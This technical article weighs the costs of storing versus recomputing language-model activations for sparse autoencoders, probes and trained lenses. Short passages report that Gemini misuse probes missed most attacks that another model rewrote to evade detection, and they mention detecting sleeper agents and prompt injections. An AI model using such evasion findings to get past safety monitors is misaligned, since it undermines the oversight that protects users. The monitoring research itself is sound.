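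These results are less favourable to storage than the Gemma Scope paper (Lieberum et al.), which found that storing activations for 10–100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. At Akave's price, storing the site's activations costs $540 for ten days and $5,400 for a hundred, while one run of the model costs $1,300–4,550. Storage therefore ranges from about eight times cheaper than one run to four times more expensive.

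For storing activations to be ten times cheaper than recomputing them, storage would have to cost between $0.36 and $12.60 per terabyte per month, depending on the speed of the model and how long the activations are kept. Google owns its drives and may well pay that little. It may also have generated the activations on slower hardware than an H100. Lieberum and colleagues say that the exact numbers depend on the model and the infrastructure. They expect the relationship to hold in general, but it doesn't seem to hold for a small model on rented hardware.

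The case for storage is much stronger for Kimi K2 Thinking than in the Gemma example. Storing Goodfire's 33 TB would cost about $495 a month at Akave's price, while the recording took about 476 GPU-hours, or $6,200 at $13 per GPU-hour. A month of storage would cost about a twelfth as much as a second run, or about a third as much if GPUs were a quarter of that price. Each stored byte saves nearly five times as much computation as in the Gemma example, because Kimi K2 Thinking does more work per token and Goodfire stored fewer bytes per token.

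Where the data is stored can matter more than any of this. Some cloud providers charge egress fees for moving data out of their network. BlockEden.xyz estimates that Amazon charges roughly $184 for 2 TB. At that rate, reading the data for the Gemma site once from outside the network would cost about $10,000, more than twice the cost of the most expensive run of the model above. Tilde Research advises users to put their GPUs in the same region or data centre as the storage.

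Recomputing also has to produce activations as fast as the trainer uses them. In Gemma Scope, training an SAE with 131,072 features uses 91,000 vectors per second. Computing them with Gemma 2 9B during training would take about four H100s at the faster of the two speeds, in addition to the processors that train the SAE.

### When training the SAE costs more than running the model

The calculation so far leaves out the computation needed to train the SAE, which is the same in both designs. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lists six main computations in each training step: the forward passes of the encoder and decoder, and four gradients. For a model of width d and an SAE with a dictionary of M features, each takes about 2dM operations per token if the software skips none of them. Training therefore takes about 12dM operations per token.

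Gemma Scope's example supports this estimate. With d = 3,584 and M = 131,072, the formula gives 5.6 billion operations per token, or 64 trillion per second on each of the eight chips. Lieberum and colleagues report 50.8% of peak speed, which implies a peak of 126 trillion operations per second per chip, about right for a TPUv3.

Most features are inactive for any given token, so software can skip much of the work. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wrote GPU kernels that skip the inactive features in every computation except the encoder's forward pass, which has to calculate all the features to find the active ones. That leaves about 2dM operations. The table compares both versions with the 18 billion operations per token needed to run Gemma 2 9B.

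| Dictionary size | Training without skipping | Share of model's cost | Training with sparse kernels | Share of model's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.7 billion | 4% | 0.1 billion | 0.7% |
| 131,072 | 5.6 billion | 31% | 0.9 billion | 5% |
| 524,288 | 22.5 billion | 125% | 3.8 billion | 21% |
| 1,048,576 | 45.1 billion | 251% | 7.5 billion | 42% |

The two amounts of compute are equal when 12dM = 2N, or M = N/(6d), where N is the number of active parameters. This threshold is about 420,000 features for Gemma 2 9B and 760,000 for Kimi K2 Thinking. With sparse kernels, it rises to N/d, which is about 2.5 million features for Gemma and 4.5 million for Kimi.

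Training several SAEs on one recording lowers the threshold. Gemma Scope's main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting each sparsity level separately, which is about five levels for each combination of site and dictionary size. Without sparse kernels, training five SAEs with 131,072 features each takes 1.6 times as much computation as running the model once.

Storing activations saves a smaller share of the total computation as the SAEs' dictionaries get larger. For those five SAEs, running the model separately for each one would take 2.6 times as much computation in total as running it once. With about a million features per SAE, it would take only 1.3 times as much, because training the SAEs would account for most of the computation.

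Operation counts are only a rough guide to time. Lieberum and colleagues found that for small SAEs, moving data to the chips took longer than the training step itself. For large SAEs, time seems to grow in proportion to dictionary size. In a separate test, Goodfire compared dictionaries of 524,288 and 786,432 features. The larger dictionary had 1.5 times as many features, and it increased both time per step (from 0.255 to 0.384 seconds) and memory (from 45 to 67 GiB) by the same factor. Recomputing the largest intermediate results in pieces instead of storing them cut memory by about half but made each step 1.3–1.4 times as long.

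A Switch SAE is designed to reduce the remaining computation in the encoder. A router sends each vector to only one of several smaller SAEs, much as in a mixture-of-experts model. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Switch SAEs on GPT-2 small reconstructed activations less accurately than ordinary SAEs with the same number of features. With the same number of operations per vector, the Switch SAEs had more features and matched an ordinary SAE's accuracy in a fifth of the training steps. A commenter pointed out that the published code seemed to calculate the features of every small SAE and then discard most of them, so it didn't yet save the time expected from the operation counts.

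### Storing a small sample and reusing it

Both designs assume that an SAE needs new activations throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) tested whether repeatedly reusing a small stored sample is enough. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, with four dictionary sizes and three training lengths. For each combination, they varied the number of distinct vectors from the full training length down to 1/128 of it. For example, a training run of 1.28 billion vectors could use 1.28 billion distinct vectors once each, or 10 million vectors 128 times each.

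Quality here means explained variance, the share of the variation in new activations that the SAE reproduces. Very small samples worked badly. For an SAE with about 16,000 features and a training length of 128 million vectors, explained variance was 0.580 with 1 million distinct vectors and 0.639 with all 128 million. But quality soon levelled off as the sample grew. The table gives the smallest sample that came within 0.005 of the best explained variance for a training length of 1.28 billion vectors.

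| Dictionary size | Distinct vectors needed | Times each is used | Size at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 20 million | 64 | 0.16 TB |
| 32K | 40 million | 32 | 0.33 TB |
| 64K | 80 million | 16 | 0.66 TB |
| 128K | 160 million | 8 | 1.3 TB |

Doubling the dictionary doubles the sample it needs. Storing all 1.28 billion vectors would take 10.5 TB.

Koriagin and colleagues describe the declining value of repetition with a formula that converts U distinct vectors, each repeated R times after its first use, into an equivalent number of new ones:

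N_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

Here R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. While R is much smaller than R*, a repeat is almost as good as a new vector. In the simpler of the two fits, R* is 13.7 for every dictionary size, so 20 million vectors used 64 times are equivalent to about 290 million new ones. In the better fit, R* falls by about 31% each time the dictionary size doubles, so larger SAEs benefit less from repetition.

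Reusing a sample saves computation as well as storage, because the model runs only over the text in the sample. Total computation falls by less than storage, because the SAE still needs its full training. If training takes 12dM operations per token, then for an SAE of 32,768 features on Llama-3.1-8B, total computation falls by a factor of about eight and storage by a factor of 32. For 131,072 features, computation falls by a factor of 2.7 and storage by a factor of eight. These savings are theoretical, because Koriagin and colleagues didn't measure running time.

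The method would also reduce the cost of storage in the Gemma example, where a 131,072-feature SAE was trained on 8 billion vectors. If 160 million were also enough for that SAE, they would take up 2.3 TB and cost $34 a month to store at Akave's price. Running the model to produce them would take two to seven GPU-hours.

But that would mean using each vector 50 times, and Koriagin and colleagues tested that dictionary size successfully only at eight repeats. They also ran each main experiment only once, so they can't tell how much of a small difference is due to chance. A stricter tolerance of 0.0025 doubled the required sample for three of the four dictionary sizes at a training length of 640 million.

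Missing rare features is a more serious concern. If a feature occurs on each token with probability p, a sample of U independent tokens has a (1 − p)^U chance of missing it. A sample of 40 million tokens therefore has a 37% chance of missing a feature that occurs once in 40 million tokens, and reusing the same sample cannot recover it. Explained variance is an average over all tokens, so it would hardly change if many such features were missing. Koriagin and colleagues also checked four other measures and found no sharp decline at the recommended sizes. For two dictionary sizes, scores on an automated test of feature interpretability came close to their best only at 160 million vectors, compared with the recommended 40 and 80 million, but the differences were small. None of these tests specifically measures coverage of very rare features, which are one reason to record billions of tokens.

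### Why activations are shuffled

An SAE adjusts its weights after every batch, so each batch should resemble the whole dataset. But the model produces activations in the order of the text. If documents are 1,024 tokens long, 4,096 consecutive vectors come from only four documents. Features related to the topics of those documents would then get large updates while most others got almost none, and the next batch would push the weights in a different direction. Anthropic says in *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) that it shuffles activations to stop SAEs from learning spurious patterns that depend on the order.

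It is less clear how much shuffling is necessary. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations in groups of about a million. With documents of 1,024 tokens, each group covers nearly 1,000 documents, and a batch of 4,096 activations has about four from each. They suspected that a perfect shuffle wouldn't improve the results much, but they didn't test this systematically. Neither they nor Anthropic published a comparison with unshuffled data, so the size of the harm from not shuffling is unknown.

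Shuffling within a buffer doesn't help if the dataset is sorted, for example with all the code at the end. The easiest solution is to shuffle the documents before running the model, while they are still text and take up little space.

### Anthropic's multi-pass shuffle

The data for Anthropic's first SAEs fitted on a single GPU, where shuffling is easy. For larger datasets, the team generated a random order for the whole dataset and started K jobs, each responsible for 1/K of the shuffled output. Every job read all the data from beginning to end, kept the vectors in its share, and wrote them out.

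This method was quick to program but slow to run, because each of the K jobs read the whole dataset. By the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*, its 2023 study of a small one-layer model, Anthropic had 100 billion vectors of 1 KB each, or 100 TB. If each job can hold 100 GB in memory, the method needs 1,000 jobs, which together read 100 PB. A job that reads 1 GB/s takes 28 hours just to read the dataset. Anthropic reports that shuffling took hours at first and later took days.

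The replacement, adapted from a blog post by the trading firm Jane Street, works in passes:

1. Each of N jobs reads a different 1/N of the dataset.
2. It shuffles its part in memory and writes the result to K files of equal size.
3. The first files from all the jobs together form the first 1/K of the output, the second files form the next 1/K, and so on. These groups contain the right vectors but still need shuffling.
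4. If a group fits in one machine's memory, a job shuffles it and the group is finished. If not, the same procedure splits it again.

In Anthropic's example, a job holds 100 GB and writes 100 files of 1 GB. Suppose the dataset is 10 TB. In the first pass, 100 jobs each read 100 GB and write 100 files. The first file from every job adds up to 100 × 1 GB = 100 GB, which fits in memory, so a second pass completes the shuffle. Each additional pass multiplies the possible size by 100:

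| Passes | Largest dataset |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 GB |
| 2 | 10 TB |
| 3 | 1 PB |
| 4 | 100 PB |

In general, p passes can shuffle 100 GB × 100^(p − 1) of data. The 100 TB dataset needs three passes, which read 300 TB in total. This is less than 1/300 of the 100 PB for the first method. Because the jobs work on separate parts of the data, adding machines also makes each pass faster.

The resulting order spreads the data slightly more evenly than a truly random order would, because every group gets exactly the same amount of data from each job. This makes no practical difference to an SAE.

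Gemma Scope shuffles activations in groups of a million, which needs no extra passes over the disk. If this works as well as Lieberum and colleagues suspect, Anthropic's full shuffle is more than an SAE requires. But Anthropic says its shuffles have run quickly and without problems since the change.

### Finding the texts that activate each feature

The features of a trained SAE have no names, so researchers work out what each one represents by looking at passages where it is active. Anthropic collects these passages for millions of features from a dataset of 100 million tokens, and it wants examples at different strengths as well as the strongest ones. It saves the model's activations for this dataset in S3 so that it doesn't have to run the model again for the search.

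The search first divides the dataset and the features among many jobs. Each job goes through its part of the dataset and, for each of its features, keeps the K tokens with the strongest activation and another 10K random tokens that activate the feature. Other jobs, each handling some of the features, then combine the results. They don't need to reread the dataset, because a token among the K strongest overall must also be among the K strongest in its part.

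Researchers also want to see how strongly the feature responds to the words around each example. In Anthropic's first version, each job took a group of features and loaded the activations for their examples. But the examples were scattered throughout the dataset, so a job couldn't read only the data it needed. With K = 10, each feature has up to 110 examples, so a million features have up to 110 million. That is more than the number of tokens in the dataset, so almost every part of the dataset is needed for at least one feature.

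Anthropic solved this by adding another pass over the dataset. Each job reads one part of the saved activations in order and copies the vectors needed for each group of features into a separate file for that group. Later jobs read only the files for their own features, calculate the activations on the surrounding tokens, and write the results in a format the team's website can display. As in the shuffle, sorting the data by destination replaces a huge number of scattered reads with a few long ones.

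For a model like Gemma 2 9B, storing the data for such a search would be cheap. Activations for 100 million tokens at one site take up 1.4 TB at 32 bits, which costs about $21 a month to store at Akave's price. Recomputing them takes one to four GPU-hours.

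## How can a study get by with recording less?

A researcher who knows what a study needs can leave out everything else, which often makes the recording hundreds of times smaller. With every method below, a later question may need something the recording left out, and then the model has to run again. Saving the text makes a new run possible and takes little space. At four bytes per token ID, 3 billion tokens take 12 GB, compared with 43 TB for their activations at one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking. The saved text should include any answers the model wrote, because models usually choose tokens partly at random and would write something different the next time.

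### Fewer layers

Recording one of Kimi K2 Thinking's 61 layers instead of all of them reduces the data by a factor of 61. A researcher who doesn't know which layer to choose can first record all 61 at the last token of each of 1,000 prompts. This sample takes 874 MB and is enough to train a simple probe on each layer and pick the best layer for the full recording. In DMI-Lib, switching off the hooks for the other layers also removes their overhead.

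Recording only every fourth layer reduces the data by a factor of about four. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers usually hold similar information, and skipping some probably does little harm to a probe. But a transcoder needs data from the exact layer it is meant to imitate, and a cross-layer transcoder needs data from every layer.

Whether storing activations makes sense can also depend on how many layers the probes use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used one layer from the middle of the model and recommend saving its activations to disk, which let them train probes on a small set of processors and evaluate them on CPUs without loading Gemini each time. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) recommend generating activations during training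 instead. Kramár and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the number of layers, since the Cunningham team's probes use several and would need several times the storage.

### Fewer positions and shorter texts

Many studies need activations from only a few tokens in each text. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) asked whether a reasoning model decides to use a tool before it starts to reason. They generated the reasoning with vLLM and saved the text. Then they ran the model over the complete text, with hooks on its layers, and kept the residual stream at nine positions. These included the last token before the reasoning, several points between 5% and 75% of the way through it, and the first token after it.

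Two passes suit this design because nobody knows which token is 75% of the way through the reasoning until the reasoning ends. A single pass would have to save the activations for every token and discard most of them later.

For Qwen3-4B, the reasoning averaged about 340 tokens in 200 test examples, so keeping nine positions reduces the data by a factor of 38. The team also recorded only every fourth layer plus the last, or about ten of the 36 layers. For the 3,652 multiple-choice questions in their main benchmark, the recorded activations take up about 1.7 GB at 16 bits. Recording every layer for every reasoning token would take 229 GB, or 136 times as much. The second pass still has to process all the text, so recording less only saves storage.

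The small recording was enough for the main result. Before the first reasoning token, probes predicted the model's decision with scores above 90% for both models on both benchmarks, where guessing gives 50%. About 5% of the way into the reasoning, the scores dropped, and they recovered later. Recording nine positions can reveal such a drop, but not which words cause it. The paper doesn't compare the small recording with a full one, so it doesn't measure what the probes lost by using less data.

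Kramár and colleagues measured a loss from leaving out long texts. Training on long texts took more than ten times the resources for similar results, so they trained on short texts and conversations and tested on long ones. The table shows the results for one choice of decision thresholds.

| Probe | Attacks missed in long texts | Harmless long texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 100% | 0% |
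| Attention probe | 92.2% | 0% |
| Attention probe, best window of ten tokens | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring token per head | 2.2% | 3.8% |

A recording of short texts can be enough for a probe that will be used on long ones, but only if the probe's design allows for the difference in length. Averaging across tokens, whether equally or with the learned weights of an attention probe, fails on very long texts because a short harmful passage has little effect on the average. Taking the highest score avoids this problem but flags more harmless texts.

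### Stopping at the last layer needed

Later layers can't affect earlier ones, so the software can stop running the model once it has recorded the last layer the study needs. The recorded vectors are the same as those from a full run, so this saves computation but not storage.

Stopping the model at the recorded layer can save a lot of time because running the model often takes much longer than training on its activations. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that producing activations from Mistral-7B took about 25 times as long as the training passes of its SAE variant on them. In that measurement, the model ran all 32 layers to record layer 8. Stopping at layer 8 would cut the model's running time to roughly a quarter and the total time by a factor of about 3.6. These two savings are estimates, and there seems to be no published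 measurement of them.

The software doesn't need to load the layers after the last one recorded, which frees memory. On eight H100s, loading only half the layers of Kimi K2.5 would leave about 44 GB free per GPU instead of 8 GB, which allows larger batches.

Stopping early rules out anything that needs the model's output. The model can't generate text, and researchers can't compare the tuned lens's predictions with the model's final ones. They can still generate any text they need beforehand with the full model, as with the nine positions above.

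### Lower precision and lossless compression

Storing values at 16 bits instead of 32 halves the size of a recording, and using 8 bits halves it again. Gemma Scope used 32 bits, so 16-bit storage would have saved about 10 PB.

Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, tested how lower precision affects SAEs. In one test, Yeung ran an SAE trained on 32-bit activations on compressed activations, then compared its feature activations with those it produced from the originals. They matched more closely at higher precision. Ranking the formats by the distance between the original and compressed vectors gave nearly the same order, so a researcher can compare formats without training anything.

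In the other test, Yeung trained a new SAE on the compressed activations and counted how many of the original features it found again. The table gives results for GPT-2.

| Change before retraining | Original features found again |
|---|---|
| One value in a million changed by the smallest possible 32-bit step | 70.5% |
| All values rounded to 16 bits (fp16) | 60.6% |
| Different random seed | 23.0% |

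An almost imperceptible change to the data loses 30% of an SAE's features, because small differences grow during training. Rounding to 16 bits loses 39%, only about ten percentage points more, and changing the seed loses far more than either. Higher precision therefore won't give a study exactly the same features from one SAE to the next.

Even storing activations at 8 bits may be acceptable. At the smallest budget in the study, running the model itself in bfloat16, as many recordings already do, lost slightly more features than storing activations at 8 bits after a rotation. The rotation spreads unusually large values over all the coordinates, so the other values don't have to be rounded coarsely. Yeung recommends measuring the effect of a format separately for each site, which takes four training runs and two evaluation passes. That is practical for a small SAE but takes a lot of compute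 for one with a million features.

No comparable test seems to have been published for probes trained on quantised activations. A linear probe is probably less sensitive to rounding than an SAE, because it adds up thousands of coordinates and their rounding errors should partly cancel.

Lossless compression saves less space than methods that discard information. Goodfire's recording shrank by a factor of about 1.3, if the originals were 16-bit. The possible saving depends on the number format. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) found that the 8 exponent bits of bfloat16 weights carry only about 2.6 bits of information, while the other 8 bits are nearly incompressible, so each weight needs about 10.6 bits. Goodfire's activations took about 12.3 bits per value, so either their exponents vary more or the compression was less efficient.

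An fp16 value has five exponent bits. If the other 11 bits can't be compressed, lossless compression can shrink the data by at most a factor of 1.45. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) describes a system that compresses fp16 activations before sending them between machines. The system uses lossless compression because rounding would change the inputs to the model's later layers. Rounding a recording doesn't affect those layers, since the model continues with its original values.

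Compression works better on activations that are mostly zeros. *BitSparse* (2026) stores such activations exactly for MLPs that use ReLU, a function that turns negative values into zeros. Activations in the residual stream are not mostly zeros, and neither are the neuron activations in SwiGLU models such as Llama.

### Random samples of tokens

A study can also record fewer tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh and Mathai (2026) trained four types of SAE on three language models, using 5 million to 500 million tokens. The SAEs often reconstructed activations almost as well with much less data, but they didn't learn the same features. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens strictly matched those learned from 500 million. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

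These figures overstate the loss from using a smaller sample if the SAEs also differ for other reasons. Yeung's SAEs shared just 23% of their features when only the seed changed, so a low match doesn't prove that the smaller sample caused the difference. The two studies use different models and may define a match differently, so one figure can't simply be subtracted from the other.

How researchers choose the sample also matters. Random samples kept the original distribution of activations and generally gave better reconstruction, while features from samples chosen for diversity often scored higher on an automated interpretability test.

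With a fixed amount of storage, a researcher can keep the vectors for every token in a few texts or sample tokens from many more. Neighbouring tokens share a topic, so 160 million vectors cover more subjects if they are one in ten of 1.6 billion tokens. The model then has to process ten times as much text, so sampling makes sense when storage is scarcer than GPU time.

Sampling tokens within a text is risky for a probe that looks for a short passage. If five tokens reveal a harmful request and the software keeps a random tenth of all tokens, the sample misses all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. Draft models can't use such a sample because they need whole sequences.

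### Running totals

Some studies need only averages or other statistics, so the software can add each vector to a running total and then discard the vector. For one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, the count, sum, sum of squares and largest value of each coordinate take about 230 KB at 64 bits. That size stays the same however much text the model processes. For 3 billion tokens, the statistics take about 190 million times less space than the vectors would. The sums need 64 bits because a 32-bit running sum of ones stops growing at about 16.8 million.

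Many methods need only running totals of the activations. Esakkiraja and colleagues changed their models' decisions by adding a direction to the residual stream. This direction was the difference between the average activations for examples with and without a tool call, so it can be calculated from two sums and two counts. The direction that detected sleeper agents was also a difference between two averages. Also keeping the sum of the products of each pair of coordinates takes 411 MB, about 100,000 times less than storing the vectors, and allows principal component analysis and least-squares probes.

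Storing only averages doesn't work for SAEs and logistic-regression probes, which need the individual vectors. Averages can also hide the pattern of interest. For example, a coordinate that is +10 for half the tokens and −10 for the other half averages zero.

Sometimes a study can keep only summary statistics. In a vLLM forum thread, *Is there a hook/flag to capture activation statistics during inference*, the user ManikandanB asked how to collect maxima, averages and histograms of activations from live traffic, to quantise a model more accurately. According to an automated reply, vLLM probably had no built-in way to do this. Another participant suggested logging the tokens and recomputing the activations later, but ManikandanB wasn't allowed to keep customers' data. Without the tokens, nobody can repeat the run if the statistics turn out to be the wrong ones.

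### Probes and SAEs that run beside the model

If a study already has a trained probe or SAE, it can run it on each vector on the GPU and copy off only the result. If an SAE has 50 active features for a token, storing each feature's index in four bytes and its strength in two takes 300 bytes in total. The table compares this with the ways of storing all 7,168 values in one vector from Kimi K2 Thinking.

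| What leaves the GPU | Bytes per token | Saving compared with 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at 32 bits | 28,672 | 0.5× |
| Vector at 16 bits | 14,336 | 1× |
| Vector at 16 bits, losslessly compressed (Goodfire) | About 11,000 | 1.3× |
| Vector at 8 bits | 7,168 | 2× |
| 50 SAE features | 300 | 48× |
| One probe score | 4 | 3,584× |

The features for 3 billion tokens would take 900 GB, which fits on a single drive. The decoder can turn them back into approximate vectors, but whatever the SAE fails to capture is lost. In tests by Koriagin and colleagues, an SAE with about 16,000 features left more than a third of the variation unexplained. Saving only the features also limits the study to one SAE.

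Running the SAE also takes computation and memory. For a dictionary of 524,288 features, the encoder needs about 7.5 billion operations per token, or 12% of what Kimi K2 Thinking uses. The encoder's weights take up 7.5 GB at 16 bits, which is almost all the free memory on one of eight H100s running the similar Kimi K2.5. Splitting the encoder across the eight GPUs reduces this to about 0.9 GB each.

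A linear probe is far cheaper, at about 14,000 operations per token. An attention probe seems harder to run during generation, since the weight of each token depends on all the others, but Kramár and colleagues show that it doesn't need the earlier activations. Each of the probe's heads computes a score s and a value v for every token, and its result is the average of the values, weighted by eˢ. The software keeps the current average A and the total weight Z. When a new token arrives, it updates them:

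Z′ = Z + eˢ

A′ = A + (eˢ / Z′) × (v − A)

For example, suppose the first two tokens each have weight 1 and value 0, so Z = 2 and A = 0. A third token with weight 8 and value 5 gives Z′ = 10 and A′ = 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4, which is the weighted average of all three values. In practice, the software stores the logarithm of Z because Z can become too large. Each head keeps two numbers, so a probe with ten heads keeps 20 numbers for a text of any length.

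Google has deployed probes of this kind with Gemini. A separate language model that checks every request can double the cost of a service if it is about as capable as the model it monitors. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. A combined system uses the probe's result when its score is clearly high or low and sends the other requests to Flash. It made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

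The comparison is with a second model, so it doesn't show how much the probe slows Gemini. The closest figure for that is the 1.84% average throughput loss with OrigaMI, whose programs also run on the GPU beside the model.

The probes were weaker against deliberate evasion. With the same thresholds as in the earlier table, the ten-token-window probe missed 70% of attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection, while Flash missed 21%. A company that saved the probe's scores but not the activations can retrain the probe on these requests only if it also kept the text and runs the model over it again.

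### Sending the code to the model

In remote execution, a researcher sends code to a machine that already runs the model and gets back only the requested results. The main public service is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University developed with NCSA, a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* reports that the US National Science Foundation supports NDIF with a $9 million award. Researchers use NDIF through NNsight, the library that was slower than newer tools in the speed tests above.

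Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe how a request works:

1. The researcher writes PyTorch code that reads or changes activations. NNsight doesn't run it immediately but turns it into an intervention graph, a description of each operation and the point in the model where it belongs.
2. With the setting `remote=True`, NNsight sends the graph to NDIF.
3. NDIF passes it to every GPU that holds part of the model, and the GPUs run the researcher's operations along with the model's own.
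4. NDIF collects the results and returns only the values that the researcher marked with `.save()`.

In one example, the code sets three neurons in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B to 10 while the model processes "The truth is the". The model then continues with a word such as "lie" instead of "truth". The code can use a value from an early layer to change a later one, but not the reverse, because the later value doesn't exist yet.

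The saving depends on how much of the analysis the researcher runs on the server. Suppose a study applies a probe at each of the 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B, for 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens. If the code marks the whole residual stream with `.save()`, the researcher has to download 413 GB, which takes about nine hours at 100 megabits per second. If the code applies the probes on the server and saves only the scores, at two bytes each, the download is 25 MB and takes two seconds. This is smaller by a factor of 16,384, the width of the model.

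In June 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot" and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 as "warm", which presumably means they have to be loaded before use. The two warm models can't both be ready at once because they don't fit together on NDIF's largest server, which has eight H200 GPUs with about 1,130 GB of memory in total. The 405B model takes 810 GB at 16 bits, and DeepSeek R1 takes at least 671 GB at 8 bits. NDIF's six other servers are smaller, with four A40s each. Kimi K3 wouldn't fit even on the H200 server, since its 2.8 trillion parameters take 1.4 TB at 4 bits.

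Researchers can also request other open models, including checkpoints saved during training, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. But the service shares its GPUs among many users and suits short experiments, some of which take less than a second. Recording activations for billions of tokens would occupy a large part of the service for days.

The access rules are not entirely clear. NDIF's *Get Started* offers a free key and describes all models as open for public use, but NDIF's *The Fabric* limits the publicly funded computers to research and education users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Researchers outside the US without a collaborator there can still use NNsight on their own hardware. People who don't program can use Workbench, a web page that runs experiments on the same models.

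## Which studies do these limits allow, and which do they rule out?

Researchers can now study one layer of the largest open models, but the published networks that link every layer cover much smaller open models. The obstacle is sometimes GPUs rather than storage. Trained lenses need GPU memory more than disk space, and methods that explain activations in words need enough GPUs to train a copy of the model.

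### Probes and trained lenses

Probe studies on a few hundred texts need the fewest resources. In the vLLM-Lens test on Kimi K2.5, saving one vector from each of the 371 texts would take only 5.3 MB. Researchers mainly need enough GPU memory for the model, and they don't need even that if NDIF hosts the model, because they can run it remotely.

A trained lens needs a separate correction for every site. In August 2026, Pettyjohn and colleagues used a framework called OmniLens to train lenses at 482 sites in Llama 3.3 70B, with six in each of the 80 layers, one at the start and one at the end. Earlier work had trained lenses only on models of up to 20 billion parameters, although another team working at the same time as Pettyjohn's reached 32 billion.

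An ordinary tuned lens multiplies each activation by a d × d matrix and adds a vector of d numbers. At a width of d = 8,192, that takes 67 million weights per site, or 32 billion for all 482 sites. Training also stores a gradient and two running averages for each weight, which brings the total to 12 bytes per weight, or 388 GB. OmniLens puts a full copy of the lenses on every GPU, and the A100s in this project had 40 GB each, so ordinary tuned lenses for all 482 sites would not fit.

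OmniLens replaces the large matrix with

I + (α/r) × B × A

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged, and α sets the size of the correction. A has r rows and d columns, and B has d rows and r columns. Each site needs 2dr + d weights. With r = 64, that is 1.06 million weights, which is 98.4% fewer, and the training memory for all the lenses falls to 6.1 GB.

The 388 GB needed for the lenses is a barrier only because every GPU holds a full copy. Pettyjohn and colleagues used 96 GPUs, so software that split the lenses among them would need about 4 GB on each. Low-rank lenses are the simpler solution, but ordinary lenses for a 70B model are also possible.

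The other cost comes from the vocabulary. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the lens's probabilities Q are from the model's final probabilities P:

Σ P(v) × log(P(v) / Q(v))

For every token, the sum covers all 128,256 entries in Llama's vocabulary. OmniLens can instead score only the k most likely entries, which saves the most memory but changes the objective. It can also score those entries exactly and estimate the rest from a random sample. If the k entries have a combined probability of 0.95, the estimate for the rest is 0.05 times the average of log(P/Q) over the sampled entries. On average, the exact part plus this estimate equals the full sum. The table shows the effect on GPT-2 Small, with r = 64 throughout.

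| Entries scored | Peak memory | Divergence, last layer | Divergence, average of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16.3 GB | 0.043 | 0.600 |
| 256 most likely | 4.7 GB | 0.054 | 1.053 |
| 256 most likely and 256 sampled | 8.2 GB | 0.067 | 0.637 |

Scoring only the most likely entries works well in late layers but poorly in early layers, where the lens's predictions differ most from the model's final predictions.

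Low-rank lenses made the 70B run possible, while partial-vocabulary training contributed little. With these lenses, training on the full vocabulary used 35.5 GB per GPU, and training on a sample of it used 34.7 GB. The memory saving from partial-vocabulary training matters more for long texts. On Llama 3 8B, full-vocabulary training ran out of memory above 2,048 tokens, while both partial-vocabulary versions worked at 4,096.

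The 70B run took about 360 node-hours on nodes with four GPUs, or 1,440 GPU-hours. It used 250 training steps of 393,216 tokens each, about 98 million tokens in all. Storing the activations from every site at 16 bits would have taken 776 TB, but the software used them immediately and then discarded them.

Pettyjohn and colleagues also ran eight training steps on Llama 3.1 405B, with one site per layer, which they describe as only a systems demonstration. Each step processed 24,576 tokens and took about 5.5 minutes on 96 GPUs. At that speed, processing as many tokens as they used for the 70B model would take 15 days, so training a useful lens for the 405B model is feasible but requires a lot of GPU time.

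The benefits of training are less clear than the savings. One application is detecting prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to make a model misbehave. Guessing scores 0.5 on this test. Over ten tasks on the 70B model, OmniLens averaged 0.889 and the untrained logit lens averaged 0.862. On the 8B model, the logit lens did better, averaging 0.920 to OmniLens's 0.893.

Earlier work had looked for toxic language only in attention heads, but this study covered many types of site. On the 8B model, MLP outputs showed the least toxicity through the lens, but changing them reduced toxic output the most. A study that recorded only the sites where the lens showed the most toxicity would have missed the best place to intervene.

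### Sparse autoencoders for one layer

Training a sparse autoencoder on one layer requires activations from only one site, but for many more tokens. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues trained two on layer 42 of Qwen3.6-27B, using about a billion token activations each (*Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, 2026). Storing a billion of these activations at 16 bits per value takes 10.2 TB. One GPU was enough to train the smaller autoencoder, which has 131,072 features.

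The larger SAE has 2.1 million features and about 21 billion weights, nearly as many as the model. The team split the features among eight GPUs. Based on the operation counts given earlier, training this SAE would take about 2.4 times as much computation as running the model, unless sparse kernels skipped some of the work.

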